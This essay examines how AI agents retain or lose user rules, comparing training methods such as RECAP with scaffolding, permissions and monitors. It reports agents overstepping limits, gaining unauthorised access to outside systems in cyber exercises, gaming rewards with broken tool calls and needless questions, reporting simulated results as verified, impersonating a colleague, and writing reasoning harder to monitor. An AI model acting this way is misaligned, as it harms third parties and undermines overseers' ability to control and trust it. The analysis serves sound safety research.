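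The agent continues from its summary as usual. For each token it writes, the researchers calculate how likely each possible next token was, given the summary, and how likely it would have been if the same model had seen the full history. They call these differences behaviour distortion and measure them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of token x given the summary, and q(x) is its probability given the full history. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

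Suppose an email agent is choosing between deleting a message and asking for approval, and that each choice is a single token. With the full conversation, which contains a rule to ask first, it has a 1% chance of deleting. With a summary that has lost the rule, it has a 40% chance. The divergence is:

D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) ≈ 1.48 − 0.30 = 1.18

Training adds up these values over the agent's later actions and gives the summary a lower reward when the total is higher. It also adjusts the later actions towards what the agent would have done with the full history. A summary that loses a rule therefore receives a lower reward if the loss changes the agent's behaviour, even if the task still succeeds.

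Jiang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model (4 billion weights) with RECAP and compared it with the same model trained only on task success. The RECAP model scored 4.6 percentage points higher on web research and 4.3 higher on programming, and took about as long to train. These are also task scores, so they don't measure whether the model followed more rules. The harness also kept the original task instruction word for word, so a rule in the opening request never depended on the summary.

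This method would have two other limits if it were used for constraints. The comparison for each summary ends at the next compaction, so training would not reward a summary for keeping a rule that first matters after that. The method also treats the agent's behaviour with the full conversation as correct. If the agent would have broken the rule even with the full conversation, this part of the training preserves the violation. This part of the training can therefore raise r but does little for v_kept.

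A developer can also train a separate model and leave the agent unchanged, as Wu and colleagues did with their memory agent. Running a second model costs more, but the developer can replace it without retraining the agent.

### Changing the weights during use

In principle, a developer could store a user's rule in a model's weights by retraining the model after the user states the rule. Cursor already updates Composer from live use, though for a different purpose. According to daily.dev, which summarises a Cursor post, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and releases a new version every five hours. With this training, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

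The model also learned to game the rewards. It produced broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These questions would be a particular problem for an approval rule, because the agent might be asking to avoid a penalty rather than because the decision needed the user.

Cursor trains one model for all its users, so it can't train in both one user's rule to ask before every edit and another's rule never to ask. Individual rules would require separate weights for each user, and even with an update every five hours, a rule Yue typed at six in the evening might not take effect until eleven.

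A rule in a model's weights is also hard to inspect. A user can read an instruction file, but the weights are billions of numbers, and no single one contains the rule. The user could ask the model what rules it follows, but the answer might not match its behaviour. Testing is more reliable but can't give certainty. If an agent obeyed a rule in all 300 test cases, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

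Revoking the rule would be harder still. The company could train the model to stop following the rule, which might change other behaviour too, or go back to an earlier version and lose everything the model had learned since. Users of a hosted model can't take either step. With the other training methods, users' own rules stay in text that they can delete, and only the general habit of following rules is in the weights.

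### Failed runs in which agents ignored the evidence

Better retention doesn't help if an agent ignores what is in its context. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The agents worked in teams, mostly on research questions but also on some programming tasks.

Errors tended to begin early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections. Across all 95 runs, the most common origin was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%).

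In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. In 60 (88%), they either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These results show that putting the right information in the context was often not enough to prevent a failure. They don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the researchers studied only failed runs and so excluded those in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

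An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so they got stuck again.

Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, so the restored agents would have repeated the error. Rollback is less effective when agents change things outside the test environment, but almost none of these runs did, so 35 is a low figure.

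A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers had no measure of how well it agreed with human annotators. They could compare its results with existing human labels in the 88 runs, although those labels mark the decisive mistake, which is not necessarily the first. Claude's labels and the human labels were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The runs also came from older multi-agent systems, such as Magentic-One and MetaGPT, so current agents may use contradicting evidence more often.

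Claude also assessed which kinds of control could have caught each error. By its estimate, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have caught 67%. Both are forms of scaffolding, but the researchers didn't rerun the tasks with them to see whether they worked.

### When the stated boundary is wrong

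An agent can also remember its instructions perfectly and still do harm because they contain false information. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

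In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its new assessment identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

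Anthropic tested the first explanation by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to identify the system as real. The false statement in the prompt therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

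Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An explicit list of permitted systems would probably have helped in this case.

Newer models fail less often, but they still fail. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, but it is hard to know how they would behave on a real system.

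Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But the incidents show why an agent needs to question a stated boundary when the evidence contradicts it, since a rule kept word for word would have preserved the mistake.

### Arguments that scaffolding can be enough

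One argument is that a limit on what an agent can reach, such as read-only access to an inbox, works regardless of what the model remembers or believes. Anthropic believes the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended.

The best reply is that isolation is itself scaffolding, and here it failed through an ordinary mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a different harness failure in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, where a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anthropic argues that a model should behave appropriately when its other protections fail. Defenders of scaffolding can answer that developers can add a second barrier and test both, but can't yet say what caused the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

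The evidence on lost rules also favours scaffolding, since pinning and the extractor that Wang and colleagues built both worked well without changing the agent's model. The training methods discussed here have no comparable results for constraints.

However, restoring a rule can't make a model obey it, as the inbox experiment and the quoted bans on AI contributions showed. A gate could block those actions, but not a violation that takes good judgement to recognise.

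A third argument is that people need to be able to read and revoke an agent's rules, because they disagree about what it should do and their rules change. This is a strong objection to storing individual rules in the model's weights. It is a weaker objection to training a general habit of following rules, since a model with that habit can still take its rules from a file the user controls.

### Arguments that it cannot

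Scaffolding can enforce only the limits someone has thought to set. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of finding his, sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Few developers would think to write a rule against that. OpenAI says the monitoring it runs alongside Astra "cannot replace alignment", because the goal is a model that stays within its authorised scope without intervention.

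But a developer can prevent bad actions without foreseeing each one. If the agent's account had lacked permission to edit user profiles, the renaming would have failed. Tight permissions also prevent useful work, however. An agent that should delete mail only after approval still needs permission to delete mail, so something has to judge whether each deletion has approval.

Another objection is that many checks depend on models, which other models can mislead. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's tests because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Developers can respond by choosing checks that are harder to mislead. Anthropic's new live monitors caught these behaviours reliably, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents tested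 but missed the third.

OpenAI's figures let us directly compare the effect of a better model with that of an added check. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Codex's automated reviewer. The table shows the rate of misaligned outcomes.

| Model | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
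| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Astra did better alone than Sol did with the reviewer, which supports the view that improving the model matters most. But the reviewer removed about four-fifths of Sol's misaligned outcomes without retraining, and Astra also did slightly better with it. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of check, so it doesn't show what a full set of gates and permissions would achieve.

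Better training can also make outside checks less effective. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks.

OpenAI has also continued to store information outside the context window as its models have become more capable. It says Astra is better than earlier models at keeping track of constraints when a user sends new messages, but it also introduced a new memory system in Codex with Astra. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for requirements missing from its notes. This could recover a lost rule, but only if the agent recognises that it needs to search.
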